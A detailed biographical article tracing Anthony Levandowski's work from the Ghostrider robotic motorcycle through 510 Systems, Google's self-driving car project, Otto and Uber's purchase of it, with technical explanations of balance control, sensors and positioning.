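# Anthony Levandowski's career, from the Ghostrider motorcycle to Google, Otto, Uber and Pronto

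## Berkeley and the Ghostrider motorcycle, 1998–2005

Anthony Levandowski, born in Brussels in 1980, is a French-American engineer who has spent most of his career on self-driving vehicles. He helped start the Google project that became Waymo and sold the truck company Otto to Uber in 2016. He later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google, and President Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021. He went on to run Pronto, which automates trucks in quarries and mines. Former Uber chief executive Travis Kalanick's company, Atoms, bought Pronto in 2026.

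Levandowski moved to the United States at 14 and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in industrial engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, completing the master's in May 2003. He told Nelson (2005), in *Balancing act*, a profile for an electronics-testing magazine, that the degrees taught him how to run a project but gave him little experience of control theory or of the mechanical and electrical systems a robot needs. In 1998 he founded La Raison, which built and hosted websites for small and medium-sized firms. In *Companies*, a page of his website, he recalls going door to door for customers. He later bought the motorcycle's parts through La Raison. In 2001 he and two teammates won a Sun Microsystems contest with BillSortBot, a machine of 300 Lego pieces that sorted Monopoly money by colour. He lists it in *Projects* as his earliest robot.

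### The Grand Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the Pentagon, held desert races for self-driving vehicles in March 2004 and October 2005. Congress had set the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. According to DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006), the agency hoped a cash prize would attract people who had never worked on a defence project.

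The prize went to the fastest vehicle to finish in under ten hours. Almost any ground vehicle weighing up to 20 tons could enter. Two hours before the start, each team received a data file with the route's GPS points, the width of the permitted corridor around them, and speed limits. After that, nobody on the team could steer the vehicle or contact it by radio, though DARPA staff following in a control vehicle could stop it.

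In 2004 the prize was $1 million and the course ran 142 miles across the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles. For 2005 DARPA doubled the prize and cut the course to 132 miles. That year 195 teams applied, 43 reached a qualifying event and 23 reached the race. Five vehicles completed the course, four of them inside the time limit. Stanley, a Volkswagen from Stanford University, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes.

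Levandowski's mother came across a mention of the race in her job at the European Union and e-mailed it to him. He gathered about half a dozen engineering students, paid them in burritos, and set to work in his garage. They called themselves Blue Team, after the friendly side in military exercises, and named their motorcycle Ghostrider.

### Why a motorcycle

Levandowski told IEEE Spectrum, in an interview published in 2018, that the ideas for a robotic motorcycle and a robotic forklift came up in a hot tub, and that he settled on the motorcycle when a group of motorcycles passed him on the freeway. His reasons were partly practical, since the team could not afford a Hummer and he doubted that anyone would fund the twentieth or thirtieth team to enter a four-wheeled vehicle.

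Levandowski, Schultz and colleagues also made an engineering case for the motorcycle in *Autonomous Motorcycle Platform and Navigation*, their technical paper for the 2005 race. They reasoned that computers of the time were good at controlling unstable machines but bad at perceiving their surroundings. A motorcycle is harder to control, but perception is easier because it is so narrow. It has about three feet more clearance on each side than a commercial four-by-four on the same track, so its sensors don't have to locate the edges as precisely. The team also had the army in mind, since a light machine could reach narrow mountain tracks that a truck could not.

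The team had to get the motorcycle to balance before it could test anything else on the move. A car will roll down a street without any steering control, so its builders can start testing cameras and navigation straight away, but a motorcycle falls over. In early 2003 Levandowski told the team he would give up unless the bike travelled a mile by the following Sunday.

### How steering holds a bike up

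The motorcycle balanced by steering towards the fall. If it begins to tip left, turning the front wheel left sends it into a left-hand curve. The wheels move back under its weight, and the sideways acceleration of the turn tips the body right, towards upright. The steering then eases off before the bike falls the other way. Persson (2023) notes in a thesis on riderless bicycles that steering alone is enough to balance a bicycle as long as it moves fast enough.

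How much steering does it take? Gravity pulls a leaning bike down with a torque proportional to g × sin(lean), where lean is the angle from vertical and g is 9.8 m/s². The turn pushes it up with a torque proportional to (v²/R) × cos(lean), where v is the speed and R the radius of the curve. The mass of the bike and the height of its centre of gravity multiply both sides and cancel. The two torques balance when

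tan(lean) = v²/(gR)

At 15 mph (6.7 m/s), a bike leaning 10° turns with a radius of about 26 m. The steering angle is roughly the wheelbase divided by that radius, or about 2.6° for an assumed wheelbase of 1.2 m. At 30 mph, the same lean needs a radius of about 104 m and a steering angle of only 0.7°. The University of Toronto's *Landmark-based bike motion planning* uses the same relation in its bike controller. Each lean has one steering angle that holds it, and steering tighter than that raises the bike, while steering looser lets it drop.

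IEEE Spectrum described Ghostrider as turning by leaning into a curve with its handlebars straight. A motorcycle cannot hold a turn with its handlebars exactly straight, but by these numbers they would be less than a degree off at 30 mph.

The bike was harder to balance at low speed. At 5 mph, the same 10° lean requires a curve with a radius of under 3 m and about 23° of steering, and the motor has to turn the wheel that far before the bike hits the ground. Shortly before the 2004 race, Levandowski said in New Atlas' *Autonomous Motorcycle to contest DARPA Grand Challenge* that the team had finally traced the bike's crashes, more than 100 of them, to steering that could not correct itself quickly enough. He told Design News (2004) that he had bought a $250 steering motor when he should have spent about $3,000.

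All of this depends on knowing the lean angle from moment to moment. The bike measured it with inertial measurement units (IMUs), which contain gyroscopes to sense rotation and accelerometers to sense acceleration, including the pull of gravity. Gyroscopes respond quickly, but their small errors add up over time. Accelerometers don't drift in that way, but every bump disturbs them. Software on the bike combined the two with a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement according to its likely error. Levandowski called the IMUs the bike's "inner ear". By 2005 the team had also built its own angle sensor, which had a resolution of 0.02° and took 100,000 readings a second, and hoped to sell it for $1,999.

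### Three controllers

The team needed three attempts to turn a lean angle into a steering command, and Levandowski and his colleagues admitted that control had caused a major delay.

The team began with fuzzy logic, a way of writing a controller as a set of loose rules ("if the bike is leaning a little and falling fast, steer hard") and blending the rules that apply at any moment. They based the rules on their intuition about how a motorcycle should behave. The controller had 125 parameters and worked well between 3 and 6 mph, but nobody could tune it by hand for higher speeds. The balance equation may explain the difficulty. The steering needed for a given lean shrinks with the square of the speed, so a response that suits 5 mph is about 36 times too strong at 30 mph.

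A nested PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller came next. A PID controller takes an error, such as the gap between the actual and the desired lean, and adds up three corrections, which are proportional to the current error, the error accumulated so far, and the rate at which the error is changing. In a nested controller, one such loop sets the target for another. Persson, Ekström and colleagues use a similar layering in *Trajectory tracking and stabilisation of a riderless bicycle*, where an outer controller calculates the lean that will keep the bicycle on its path and a PID loop moves the handlebar to reach that lean.

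This worked very well for Ghostrider on concrete and asphalt. The bike responded less well on grass and sand because the controller did not account for surface changes during a turn. The team also discovered that the integral term had been masking damage. After a crash bent the front end, the bike no longer steered straight but still balanced, because the accumulated error gradually cancelled the offset. This correction made the response sluggish, with an unpredictable delay that disrupted navigation.

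The third controller kept the PID structure but learned its parameters through reinforcement learning. The team built a model of the bike's dynamics that included random disturbances, started from its best PID values, and limited how far each could move. The software then tried out values offline on the model and kept those that performed better. After 50 miles of riding with the learned values fixed, the team let the software keep adjusting them during the ride. The values then changed with the surface and when the bike changed direction, and the bike followed its commands more closely than it had with fixed values.

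The size of the improvement is impossible to judge because the team published no measurements and declared the rest of its data proprietary. The team judged that the bike now balanced about as well as an amateur rider. It recovered better than an amateur from extreme leans and collisions, but did worse in the air, where steering has no effect and a human would shift their weight. The team had tested the learning version for 50 miles by the time it wrote its paper.

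### Cameras first, GPS second

Most of the stronger teams relied on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional picture. Levandowski rejected it as too slow and too expensive. Ultrasound's range was too short for speeds above 7 mph. Radar, which the 2004 bike had carried, "kept getting feedback off flies or something", he told Nelson. His view of lidar was less eccentric than it looks now. *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), written for a rival team, pointed out that every laser scanner in the 2004 race swept only a single line, and that one team had reached mile six with cameras alone.

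Ghostrider had two camera systems in 2005. One was stereo vision, which estimates distance from the differences between two cameras' images of the same scene. The closer a rock is, the more it shifts between the left and right images. Its distance equals the focal length times the spacing of the cameras, divided by the shift. Ghostrider's black-and-white cameras sat only 8 inches apart, so the angle between their lines of sight to a rock at 24 m and to one at 25 m differed by about 0.02°. The team gave the system's range as 25 m and its rate as 4 frames a second.

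At 15 mph, slightly above the average speed needed to finish in time, the bike travelled 1.7 m between frames and had 3.7 seconds before it reached the limit of the stereo system's range. At 30 mph it travelled 3.4 m between frames and had 1.9 seconds. Braking at 0.4 g, a reasonable guess for loose dirt, it would need about 6 m to stop from 15 mph and 23 m from 30 mph. With one frame of delay, stopping from 30 mph would use up the whole range. The stereo system therefore suited a slow, steady ride, and the bike's top speed of 40 mph was well beyond what it could support.

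Dezhen Song's group at Texas A&M University developed the other system, which used a single colour camera to pick out the road by colour and texture. A motorised gimbal over the front wheel kept all the cameras level while the bike leaned.

Each system could cover the other's weakness. Stereo vision matched patches of texture, so it found obstacles easily but struggled with smooth asphalt. The colour camera followed roads but could not reliably tell an obstacle from a change in the colour of the ground. The team intended to merge the two with another kind of Kalman filter but had not done so when it submitted its paper, most likely because of the months spent on balance, though it did not say so. Until then, Ghostrider ran on one system or the other and had that system's weakness.

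Accounts differ on how much the bike depended on GPS. Harris, in *The Unknown Start-up That Built Google's First Self-Driving Car*, a 2014 article for IEEE's magazine, wrote that it relied on "superaccurate GPS signals and a stereo camera". Levandowski and his colleagues, however, said that GPS gave the general direction and vision chose the path. Their receiver could use correction signals to improve an ordinary GPS fix. One of the two correction services they used advertised 5 cm accuracy, but they had never seen it achieve that. The receiver got corrections for only about 10% of a realistic run, and when the quality of the fix changed, the bike's calculated position jumped. Levandowski had explained to Nelson that if a vehicle's calculated position suddenly moves two metres to the right, the vehicle will correct itself into a ditch on the left. The team's account deserves more weight because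 its members had the logs.

The software prioritised vision, following the path chosen from camera data even when it led outside the official corridor. Once the bike had strayed 10 m, the software gave GPS more weight, and at 20 m it shut the bike down.

### Tests, money and two races

By the autumn of 2005 the team had made more than 800 test runs, many of them at Lake Winnemucca in Nevada, and had twice rebuilt the bike from the engine up. The runs totaled 400 miles, about three times the length of the race. According to the paper, most of that mileage came from runs of ten miles or longer. There could have been no more than 40 of these, so the other 760 or more runs covered less than 200 miles in total, an average of about a quarter of a mile each at most.

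Ghostrider's cost is uncertain. Levandowski gave IEEE Spectrum an estimate of about $100,000 for the whole project, while NOVA's *Blue Team*, a profile from the American public television series, gives a budget of $193,000. His statements at the time support the higher figure. He said in New Atlas' *DARPA Grand Challenge entrant talks about the event*, an interview after the 2004 race, that he had already put in more than $100,000 of his own money and that the full cost was "a lot more". A year later he told Nelson that his share had reached about $120,000 and that the chipmaker AMD had contributed about $40,000 in 2004. Those two sums alone come to about $160,000. The $100,000 figure is probably his own early spending, which he misremembered as the total.

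Ghostrider's first race, on March 13, 2004, ended on the start line, where the bike fell over as soon as it was released because its stabilising software was off. Levandowski told New Atlas that the team had to switch the stabiliser off whenever it pushed the bike by hand, because otherwise the steering resisted, and this had already injured one member. The DARPA representative who had launched the bike during qualifying was on crowd duty elsewhere that day, so Levandowski trained a replacement at three in the morning, with no time for a rehearsal. The handlebars had no light to show whether the stabiliser was running.

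Design News instead attributed the mistake to a less experienced crew member, and Popular Science's *PopSci's Darpa Grand Challenge Preview* (2005) attributed it to Levandowski himself. Whoever missed the switch, the design fault was the missing light, as Levandowski concluded. For 2005 the team built a board that started the subsystems automatically in the right order. The fall probably made little difference to the team's standing. Days earlier, Engadget's *Getting ready for the Grand Challenge* (2004) had reported Levandowski's admission that the bike was too slow to finish within ten hours and that the team was really hoping for government contracts.

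The 2005 bike was a child's 90cc Yamaha, which Levandowski picked for its automatic clutch. It had two arms that could push it upright again in three seconds. He told Nelson that he hoped to place in the top five and that only Carnegie Mellon had a real chance of finishing.

The qualifying event took place at the California Speedway in Fontana, on a course of about 2.5 miles with gates, a steep hill, obstacles and a 100-foot tunnel that blocked GPS. Tom's Hardware's *"Blue Team" runs self-righting motorcycle at DARPA Grand Challenge* describes Ghostrider's runs. On the first, the bike hit something near the start and toppled. Its arms swung out and stood it back up, and it rode on to cheers from the crowd, including rival teams. Just before the tunnel it hit a hay bale and fell again, and the bale propped it at an angle from which the arms could not lift it. On a later run, a tire trapped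 it the same way. At other points the bike rode around the tunnel and around a pair of metal walls it should have passed between, as one would expect of software that let the cameras overrule the corridor.

Ghostrider could stay upright, and get up after a fall, well enough to reach the last 43 of 195 entrants, but it never completed the qualifying course. In its best run it passed 20 of the 50 gates, and DARPA left it out of the 23 finalists. It was stopped by a hay bale and a tire, although a narrow vehicle was supposed to avoid such obstacles more easily.

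Levandowski went to work on robotics at ENSCO, an engineering company with its own entry in the race, before Stanford team leader Sebastian Thrun recruited him. In 2007 he donated Ghostrider to the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, which also holds Stanley.

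## 510 Systems, Street View and Google's self-driving car, 2006–2015

Levandowski had rejected lidar for Ghostrider, but he began working on it soon after the 2005 race. At ENSCO he led work on software that simulated vision and lidar for robots, according to NOVA. He also worked for Velodyne, a California company whose lidar improved greatly on the single-line scanners of the 2004 race. It used 64 lasers and covered a full circle, so it recorded the shape of its surroundings rather than a single slice. A later model returned more than 1.3 million points a second, as reported in The American Surveyor's *Topcon Announces IP-S2 HD Mapping System*.

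Sebastian Thrun, whose car Stanley had won the 2005 race, then brought him into a Stanford project called VuTool. In Levandowski's account, the team drove a donated Volkswagen around Palo Alto, the Stanford campus and San Francisco, taking pictures and recording GPS and inertial data. The team turned these into a map that let a user choose a location and look around. It met with venture capitalists, Yahoo, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2007 Google hired the whole team to speed up work on its own version, Street View.

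Shortly before joining Google as an engineer, Levandowski founded 510 Systems in Berkeley with Andrew Schultz and Pierre-Yves Droz, two engineers he knew from the university. At Google he worked on Street View's hardware and vehicles, while staying on at 510 Systems as technical adviser.

### The Street View equipment

510 Systems began with smart cameras for agriculture. It turned the camera into a positioning and timing system that helped drivers steer tractors and control bulldozers. Street View needed similar positioning data, because a photograph of a street is of little use on a map without the camera's location and direction.

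The company designed a processing board that used data from cameras, high-end GPS receivers and inertial sensors to attach a position to each image. GPS gives an absolute position only at intervals, and tall buildings and tunnels block it. At 30 mph, a receiver that reports once a second leaves gaps of 13 m. The inertial sensors track the car's motion through the gaps, and a wheel sensor measures the distance travelled to limit the inertial sensors' drift. According to Trek View, a site about street-level photography, Google's camera cars combined a Topcon GPS and inertial unit with a wheel odometer in this way.

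Accurate timing matters as much as accurate position. If a car is travelling at 13 m/s and the board records a picture a tenth of a second late, the picture is placed 1.3 m along the road from where the camera took it. An error of one degree in direction shifts a building front 20 m away by about 35 cm. After each drive, Google recalculated the car's track at 100 positions a second, or one every 13 cm at that speed, and then fitted the track to its map of the road network.

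Topcon, a maker of positioning equipment that had sponsored Ghostrider, sold the finished system as the IP-S2, which could carry laser scanners as well as cameras. According to The American Surveyor's *Topcon’s IP-S2* (2009), the system's satellite receiver used two frequencies. The upper atmosphere delays each frequency by a different amount, so a receiver can compare the two and remove most of the error these delays cause.

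510 Systems' clearest contribution to Street View was the equipment that recorded where each picture was taken. Harris credits the company with developing Street View's cameras, but that is too broad, because Google designed the rings of cameras that took most of the service's later pictures.

### Who paid whom

510 Systems designed the equipment, and Topcon manufactured and sold it under contract. Google bought the system and fitted it to about 100 Toyota Priuses. For the first 18 months, Google was the only customer. Its money reached 510 Systems through Topcon, while one of 510's founders was drawing a Google salary and working on the vehicles that carried the equipment.

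Microsoft, Navteq and Nokia later used the IP-S2 for their own street maps, and Levandowski says several hundred units were sold in total. In 2008 he led Ground Truth, a Google project to replace the outside map databases that Google Maps relied on. His company's product was therefore helping Google's mapping competitors while he worked on Google's maps.

By Levandowski's account, Google knew in 2008 that he was building a robot car outside work, and from 2009 it dealt with 510 Systems directly. Neither he nor Harris gives a date by which Google knew of his stake in the company behind Topcon's product, or says who at Google chose the product. Press reports from 2008 would not have revealed the stake, since they described 510 Systems as a former employer. The Next Web judged that Google at first didn't seem to care much about his outside work. That fits Google's later dealings with 510 Systems,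 but it is not evidence that he disclosed his interest in the Street View purchases.

### A separate company for the Pribot

Early in 2008 a producer for the Discovery Channel series *Prototype This!* asked to borrow Ghostrider to deliver a pizza. The motorcycle was in the Smithsonian, so Levandowski offered to build a self-driving car. He asked Google whether it wanted to take part. Levandowski writes that Google declined and wanted it to be very clear that this was his own side project, so he named the new company Anthony's Robots. His co-founders at 510 Systems also declined, because of the liability if something went wrong.

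Levandowski registered Anthony's Robots in June 2008 and bought liability insurance for it, as reported in CBS News' *Robotic Prius Takes Itself For A Spin*. Volunteers from 510 Systems helped build the car. The two companies shared engineers and technology. Anthony's Robots held the licence to use 510's technology in self-driving vehicles on roads, and 510 kept the rights to off-road uses.

### How the Pribot drove

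The team was able to convert the car, a 2008 Prius, within a few weeks because its mapping business already produced most of the data a self-driving car needs.

A few days before filming, Levandowski drove the route in a car with lidar and built a three-dimensional map. Parked cars and pedestrians would have moved by the day of the run, so the software treated the map as probably right instead of certain.

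The Pribot then had to locate itself on that map. Ordinary GPS could be off by tens of metres, so the team used real-time kinematic (RTK) positioning. In an RTK system, a base station at a known location receives the same satellite signals as the car. Errors from the satellites and the atmosphere affect both receivers almost equally, so the car can subtract them. The car also tracks the phase of the radio wave, which is about 19 cm long, so it can work out its position to a centimetre or two. Topcon sponsored the project and supplied the base station, which had a range of 3 to 6 miles. The route was about 5 miles long.

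The car could not have relied on RTK alone. Salon's *Driverless Prius takes to the streets of San Francisco* (2008) places it on the bridge's lower deck, where the upper deck hides much of the sky. There the car must have depended more on its inertial sensors, wheel sensors and two lasers used to compare the surroundings with the stored map. Slides from Grand Idea Studio, the firm of one of the show's hosts, also list a third lidar on the roof, which scanned in every direction and gave the car a basic ability to avoid collisions.

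The team controlled the Prius through its existing electronics. The car's systems already used electrical signals, so the team had little need for motors to turn the wheel or press the pedals. Bryon Majusiak, an early 510 engineer who had also worked on Ghostrider, told Harris that the team worked out what the signals were supposed to be and then "spoofed them". The team's computer sat between the car's own systems and sent false commands, which the Prius carried out.

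On Sunday, September 7, 2008, the Pribot set off from Pier 7 at about 7:30 a.m. with nobody at the wheel. It drove along the Embarcadero, turned onto Harrison Street, joined the Bay Bridge and left it at Treasure Island. Police cars and motorcycles escorted it, and a rolling roadblock kept other traffic away. The trip took 25 minutes at an average of about 12 mph.

On the tight exit ramp the car scraped its left side against a wall. "Nobody thought to tell the robot how big it was", Majusiak said. On a bend, a car's back wheels cut inside its front wheels, by about 25 cm for a Prius turning at a 15 m radius. Software that keeps a single point of the car on a line can therefore still steer the car into a wall. Harris's photographs show damage towards the rear, which fits this explanation.

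The run showed that a small team could cheaply make an ordinary car follow a mapped route precisely, but it provided almost no evidence about driving in traffic. The Pribot could not predict what pedestrians or other drivers would do, and it did not need to because police kept them out of its way. Suzanna Musick, 510's chief executive, told Salon at the time that it was a proof of concept. Levandowski now calls the Pribot the first self-driving car to travel unmanned on public roads, although those roads had no public traffic on them during the 25-minute run.

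Levandowski told CBS News that within three years drivers would be able to buy a kit that kept a car in its lane and matched the speed of the vehicle ahead, and that he wanted to be the one to provide it.

### Project Chauffeur

In January 2009, four months after the bridge run, Google began its self-driving car project, called Project Chauffeur. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave Thrun and Levandowski what Harris calls a blank check. Anthony's Robots provided the Pribot and other hardware to get the project started.

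510 Systems did almost all the hardware integration, according to Majusiak. It obtained the cars, built the controllers and handed the vehicles to Google, where Thrun's team wrote the software. Over about two years, 510 built five more self-driving Priuses. Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot* describes a fleet of six Priuses and one Audi in May 2011. Those five cars and the Pribot would account for all six Priuses.

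The software had to deal with other people on the road, which the Pribot could not do. By early 2012 the cars had covered more than 200,000 miles. *When The Car Is The Driver* (2012), by Steve Henn of the broadcaster NPR, describes a ride in one on a busy California highway, with Levandowski watching a laptop in the passenger seat and his colleague Chris Urmson behind the wheel with his hands in his lap. The car, which had an $80,000 lidar on its roof, slowed for bends, stayed out of other drivers' blind spots and coped with a motorcycle that cut in front of it.

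### Thrun or Levandowski?

Google kept the project quiet until October 2010, when The New York Times broke the story. Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010), summarising the coverage, called the project Thrun's brainchild. Google's official history also emphasises Thrun's leadership and leaves out 510 Systems. Harris concluded in 2014 that the motivating force was "actually Levandowski", and that Google had written 510 out of the story, perhaps because a prize-winning professor made a more credible leader.

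Harris's case for 510 Systems is strong. The company built the early cars, and the timing suggests that the Pribot helped persuade Google's founders. But much of the detail comes from Majusiak and an unnamed former colleague, who saw the project from 510's side and were better placed to know who built the hardware than what persuaded Page and Brin.

Google's October 2010 announcement, reproduced by the blog Metasurfing (2010), named Levandowski along with Urmson and Mike Montemerlo, software lead of Thrun's 2005 team. It credited Levandowski with the motorcycle and with a Prius that "delivered pizza without a person inside", but that passage did not mention the company whose engineers had helped to build the Prius.

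The U.S. Department of Justice's (2019) indictment of Levandowski gives another version, stating that Google employees designed and developed both the hardware and the software. 510's engineers became Google employees only after Google bought the company in 2011. *AV engineer charged with taking trade secrets from Google to Uber* (Symonds, 2019) reports that the indictment also called Levandowski one of the group's founding members, a slightly weaker description than "co-founder", which he calls himself.

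The division of labour is more informative than any of these titles. Levandowski supplied the demonstration and, through his companies, the first cars, while Thrun's group wrote the software that let the cars drive among other people.

### The Camry on the freeway

In a 2018 New Yorker article, Charles Duhigg described a dangerous test drive from 2011. Salon's *Google engineer triggered self-driving car accident that went unreported* (2018) quotes his account at length. While a Google executive named Isaac Taylor was on paternity leave, Levandowski allegedly changed the cars' software so he could take them on routes it otherwise prohibited. Taylor found out, and another executive remembered the two men shouting at each other. Levandowski said he could only show Taylor why the change was necessary by taking a ride with him, and they set off in a self-driving Prius.

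On the freeway the Prius passed an on-ramp and boxed in a Toyota Camry that was trying to merge. A human driver could have slowed to let it in, but the software could not yet handle this situation, and the two cars sped on side by side. The Camry's driver swerved onto the right shoulder and then back to the left, and the car spun across the freeway into the median. Levandowski, the safety driver, swerved to avoid it, and the Prius did not go back. The swerve injured Taylor's spine so badly that he eventually needed several operations.

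Levandowski later e-mailed colleagues a video of the near-collision under the subject line "Prius vs. Camry" and defended the episode as a source of valuable data. He kept his leadership role and, by this account, continued to take cars off the official routes.

Duhigg attributed his account of the events on the road to unnamed "people with knowledge of events that day". Google would not show him the video or give the exact date and place, so the account is difficult to check. The company did not deny the crash, but its spokesperson called it a regrettable accident that involved only the Camry, and said the Camry's driver had not given way. Both descriptions of the merge can be correct, because a driver joining a freeway normally has to give way and a careful driver already on it will still make room. In its quoted reply, Google did not address the more serious allegation, that Levandowski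 had altered the permitted routes.

Former executives also told Duhigg of more than a dozen accidents, at least three of them serious. In one, a pickup truck rear-ended a test car that had braked suddenly because it could not distinguish a yellow light from a red one. Two Google employees later sought medical treatment. Google said it had submitted a report on the collision and that everyone had left the scene unaided. In October 2010 the press had reported only one accident, in which another driver rear-ended a Google car stopped at a traffic light. If this was the same collision, the 2010 reports left out the sudden braking.

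California did not require companies to report such collisions until 2014, and the rule covered only collisions that originated in the operation of a self-driving car. Google could have argued that the Camry crash fell outside the rule because the Prius never touched the Camry.

Levandowski said that "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern" if your job is to advance technology, and that it is always safer to leave the car in the driveway, according to Duhigg's article as quoted by KQED.

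### The unannounced purchase

Google bought 510 Systems and Anthony's Robots in October 2011. The Next Web, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives a price of about $20 million. 510 had about 40 employees by then, and Majusiak recalled that they were split roughly evenly over whether to sell to Google or try to take the company public.

Levandowski says that Google bought both companies because of how they had divided the technology. If Google had bought only 510, Anthony's Robots, the side company he had set up for a television stunt, would have kept the rights for road vehicles, which a self-driving car project needed most. Topcon received a licence to keep using the mapping system.

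Google never announced the purchase, and it made some 510 Systems employees sign agreements not to discuss it. The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) learned of it in April 2012, after an official noticed that the ownership papers for one of Google's test cars, the Pribot, listed 510 Systems and Musick instead of Google. Levandowski replied by e-mail that Google had bought the company six months earlier.

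### Nevada's driving test

The DMV was looking at those papers because of a new law that Google had helped to bring about. Until then, Google had tested its cars without official permission. Salon had reported in 2008 that testing driverless vehicles on California roads was illegal, while NPR said that nobody had forbidden or approved the tests. Levandowski explained that Google hired a lobbyist in Nevada because the state was close and "it's a lot easier to pass laws there than it is in California".

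The law passed in June 2011. It required the DMV to write rules for self-driving cars but did not immediately make the cars legal on the road, as Physics Today's *Self-driving cars get the go-ahead in Nevada* (2011) points out. The department finished the rules in February 2012 and began taking applications for test permits on March 1.

Google's car took its self-driving test in Las Vegas on May 1, 2012. Urmson sat in the driver's seat with Levandowski beside him and two examiners in the back. Harris's *How Google’s Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* uses the driving log and e-mails to show how Google influenced the test conditions. Google mapped the area, chose the 22 km route with the DMV's agreement and set limits on the roads and weather the car could encounter. The test did not include a roundabout. The DMV's director, Bruce Breslow, told colleagues that they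 could not fail an applicant for something the applicant said its vehicle could not yet do.

The route was mapped in advance, as on the Bay Bridge, but this time there was traffic. The Prius merged onto a freeway, stopped for pedestrians and backed off when a bicycle weaved in front of it. Breslow found the car "perhaps overly cautious" at some lights. Google's engineers had to take control twice. At roadworks that partly blocked the street, the car switched back and forth between automatic and manual driving and then stopped, so Urmson took over. The other examiner recorded that the car needed help with some turns.

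After a second drive in Carson City, the DMV approved the country's first licence for testing a self-driving car and on May 4 issued the plate AU-001. Google made little use of the licence. It kept most of its testing in California, and when the Nevada licence expired a year later, Google did not renew it for at least eight months.

### Pay tied to the project's value

In 2010 Google also gave the car project's staff an unusual pay plan that tied part of their pay to the project's value, because ordinary Google shares would have risen and fallen mainly with the company's advertising business. According to The Independent, some employees received bonuses and equity in the project on top of their salaries, and Google held these awards in a special entity. After several years it multiplied them by a figure based on periodic valuations and paid out some or all of the result.

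TechSpot reports that one team member's multiplier was 16, which would turn a $100,000 award into $1.6 million. The measures used to set the valuations are not public, but they evidently did not depend on sales, since the project had no commercial service when the payments grew large.

Levandowski received about $120 million, six times the reported price of his two companies. The figure came out in Google's later arbitration against him. If his multiplier was also 16, his awards started at about $7.5 million. The plan was meant to keep engineers committed to a project that would take years to earn money, but TechSpot, citing Bloomberg, reports that the payments made some of them rich enough to quit. Levandowski resigned in January 2016 to start a truck company.

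## Otto, Uber and the trade-secret cases, 2016–2022

On January 7, 2016, less than three weeks before he left Google, Levandowski wrote a note on his phone, addressed to "L", that included the words "Chauffeure is broken" and "can't do it at Google". Stroz Friedberg's *Summary Report Project Unicorn Investigation* (2016) describes the note as possibly a draft for Larry Page. The note alone does not prove that Page received the complaint.

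Levandowski had been preparing to leave for months. He told the investigators that he had been talking to Uber executives since June 2015 and had asked one of them what Uber would pay for the whole Chauffeur team. He said he only wanted to know the team's market value. At first Uber was going to buy self-driving kits for existing cars, but by the end of the year the two sides were discussing a purchase of his start-up. The start-up, then called 280 Systems, had an online workspace by November 10, eleven weeks before he resigned. A September note on his phone mentions business for Uber and includes the question "how can it not have Google IP [intellectual property] in it".

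He was also recruiting Google colleagues. By his own account, he spoke individually to more than 20 of them and held group meetings at a barbecue, on a ski trip and at his house. At the last meeting, shortly before he left, he and his partners encouraged Google employees to leave with them.

Levandowski resigned without notice on January 27 (Stroz Friedberg gives January 26 as his last day). His co-founders were Don Burnette, Claire Delaunay and Lior Ron, who had worked on Google Maps. They renamed the company Ottomotto, or Otto for short. By late March it had about 30 employees, 16 of them former Google staff by Levandowski's count.

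### A kit for existing trucks

Otto fitted existing trucks with cameras, radar, lidar, a computer and the controls that let the computer steer, brake and accelerate. The company planned to have service centres or factories install the kit, and by August 2016 it had converted five Volvo trucks.

The system was meant only for highways. A person would drive the streets at each end, and the truck would drive itself "exit to exit", as Ron put it. Highways have no pedestrians or crossings and few sharp bends, so the software has fewer situations to handle. But a heavy truck braking at 0.4 g from 65 mph (29 m/s) travels about 108 m before it stops, so its sensors have to recognise an obstacle from farther away than that. This made long-range lidar valuable to Otto, and lidar later became the centre of the company's dispute with Google.

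Otto's business case depended on the driver being able to sleep. US rules limit a truck driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a long break, enough to cover 660 miles at 60 mph. A truck that kept going while its driver slept could cover up to 1,440 miles in a day. Driver assistance needs a person watching the road, so the 11-hour limit would still have applied.

Otto launched publicly in May 2016 with a video of a truck driving on a Nevada highway with nobody in the driver's seat. Nevada's rules, which Google had lobbied for, required a licence for such tests but set no penalty for violations. Otto did not have a licence. Harris, who obtained the state's e-mails, reported that the Nevada DMV had warned Otto in advance that the drive would break the rules, and that an official afterwards called it illegal.

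In October 2016 an Otto truck carried a load of Budweiser beer along Interstate 25 between Fort Collins and Colorado Springs, a trip that Guinness World Records lists at 132 miles. A professional driver took the truck onto the interstate, switched the system on and moved to the sleeper berth until it was time to exit. State patrol cars escorted the truck, but it did not follow a lead vehicle and, unlike the Pribot in 2008, it drove among other traffic. One escorted trip is little evidence of how often the system would have needed help, which a driver would have to know before planning to sleep. Ron had said that Otto would have self-driving fleets on the road by early 2017, but it never did, and Uber closed the truck programme in July 2018.

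### What Uber paid for Otto

Uber signed the purchase agreement for Otto on April 11, 2016, less than three months after Levandowski left Google, and announced the deal in August. Levandowski took charge of all of Uber's self-driving work.

The press put Otto's price at $680 million, or 1% of Uber's stock at the time. Court documents later showed different terms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap*. Cameron Poetzscher, Uber's head of corporate development, testified that Uber had paid $100,000 in cash and promised about 12 million shares if the team met certain milestones. IEEE Spectrum took the cash figure to be a signing bonus for each employee, totaling $10 million at most. The shares were about 0.8% of Uber, worth some $566 million at its 2016 valuation.

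Levandowski's part was 5.31 million shares, worth about $250 million at that price. None of them had vested (become his to keep) when Uber fired him in 2017. Later that year the Japanese technology firm SoftBank proposed an investment that valued Uber at $33 a share, which made the other 6.69 million shares worth about $221 million. That figure was probably too high, because other members of the team had also left. The reports had also mentioned 20% of future trucking profits, but that arrangement appears to have belonged to a separate company, Otto Trucking, which Uber had agreed to buy but had not bought.

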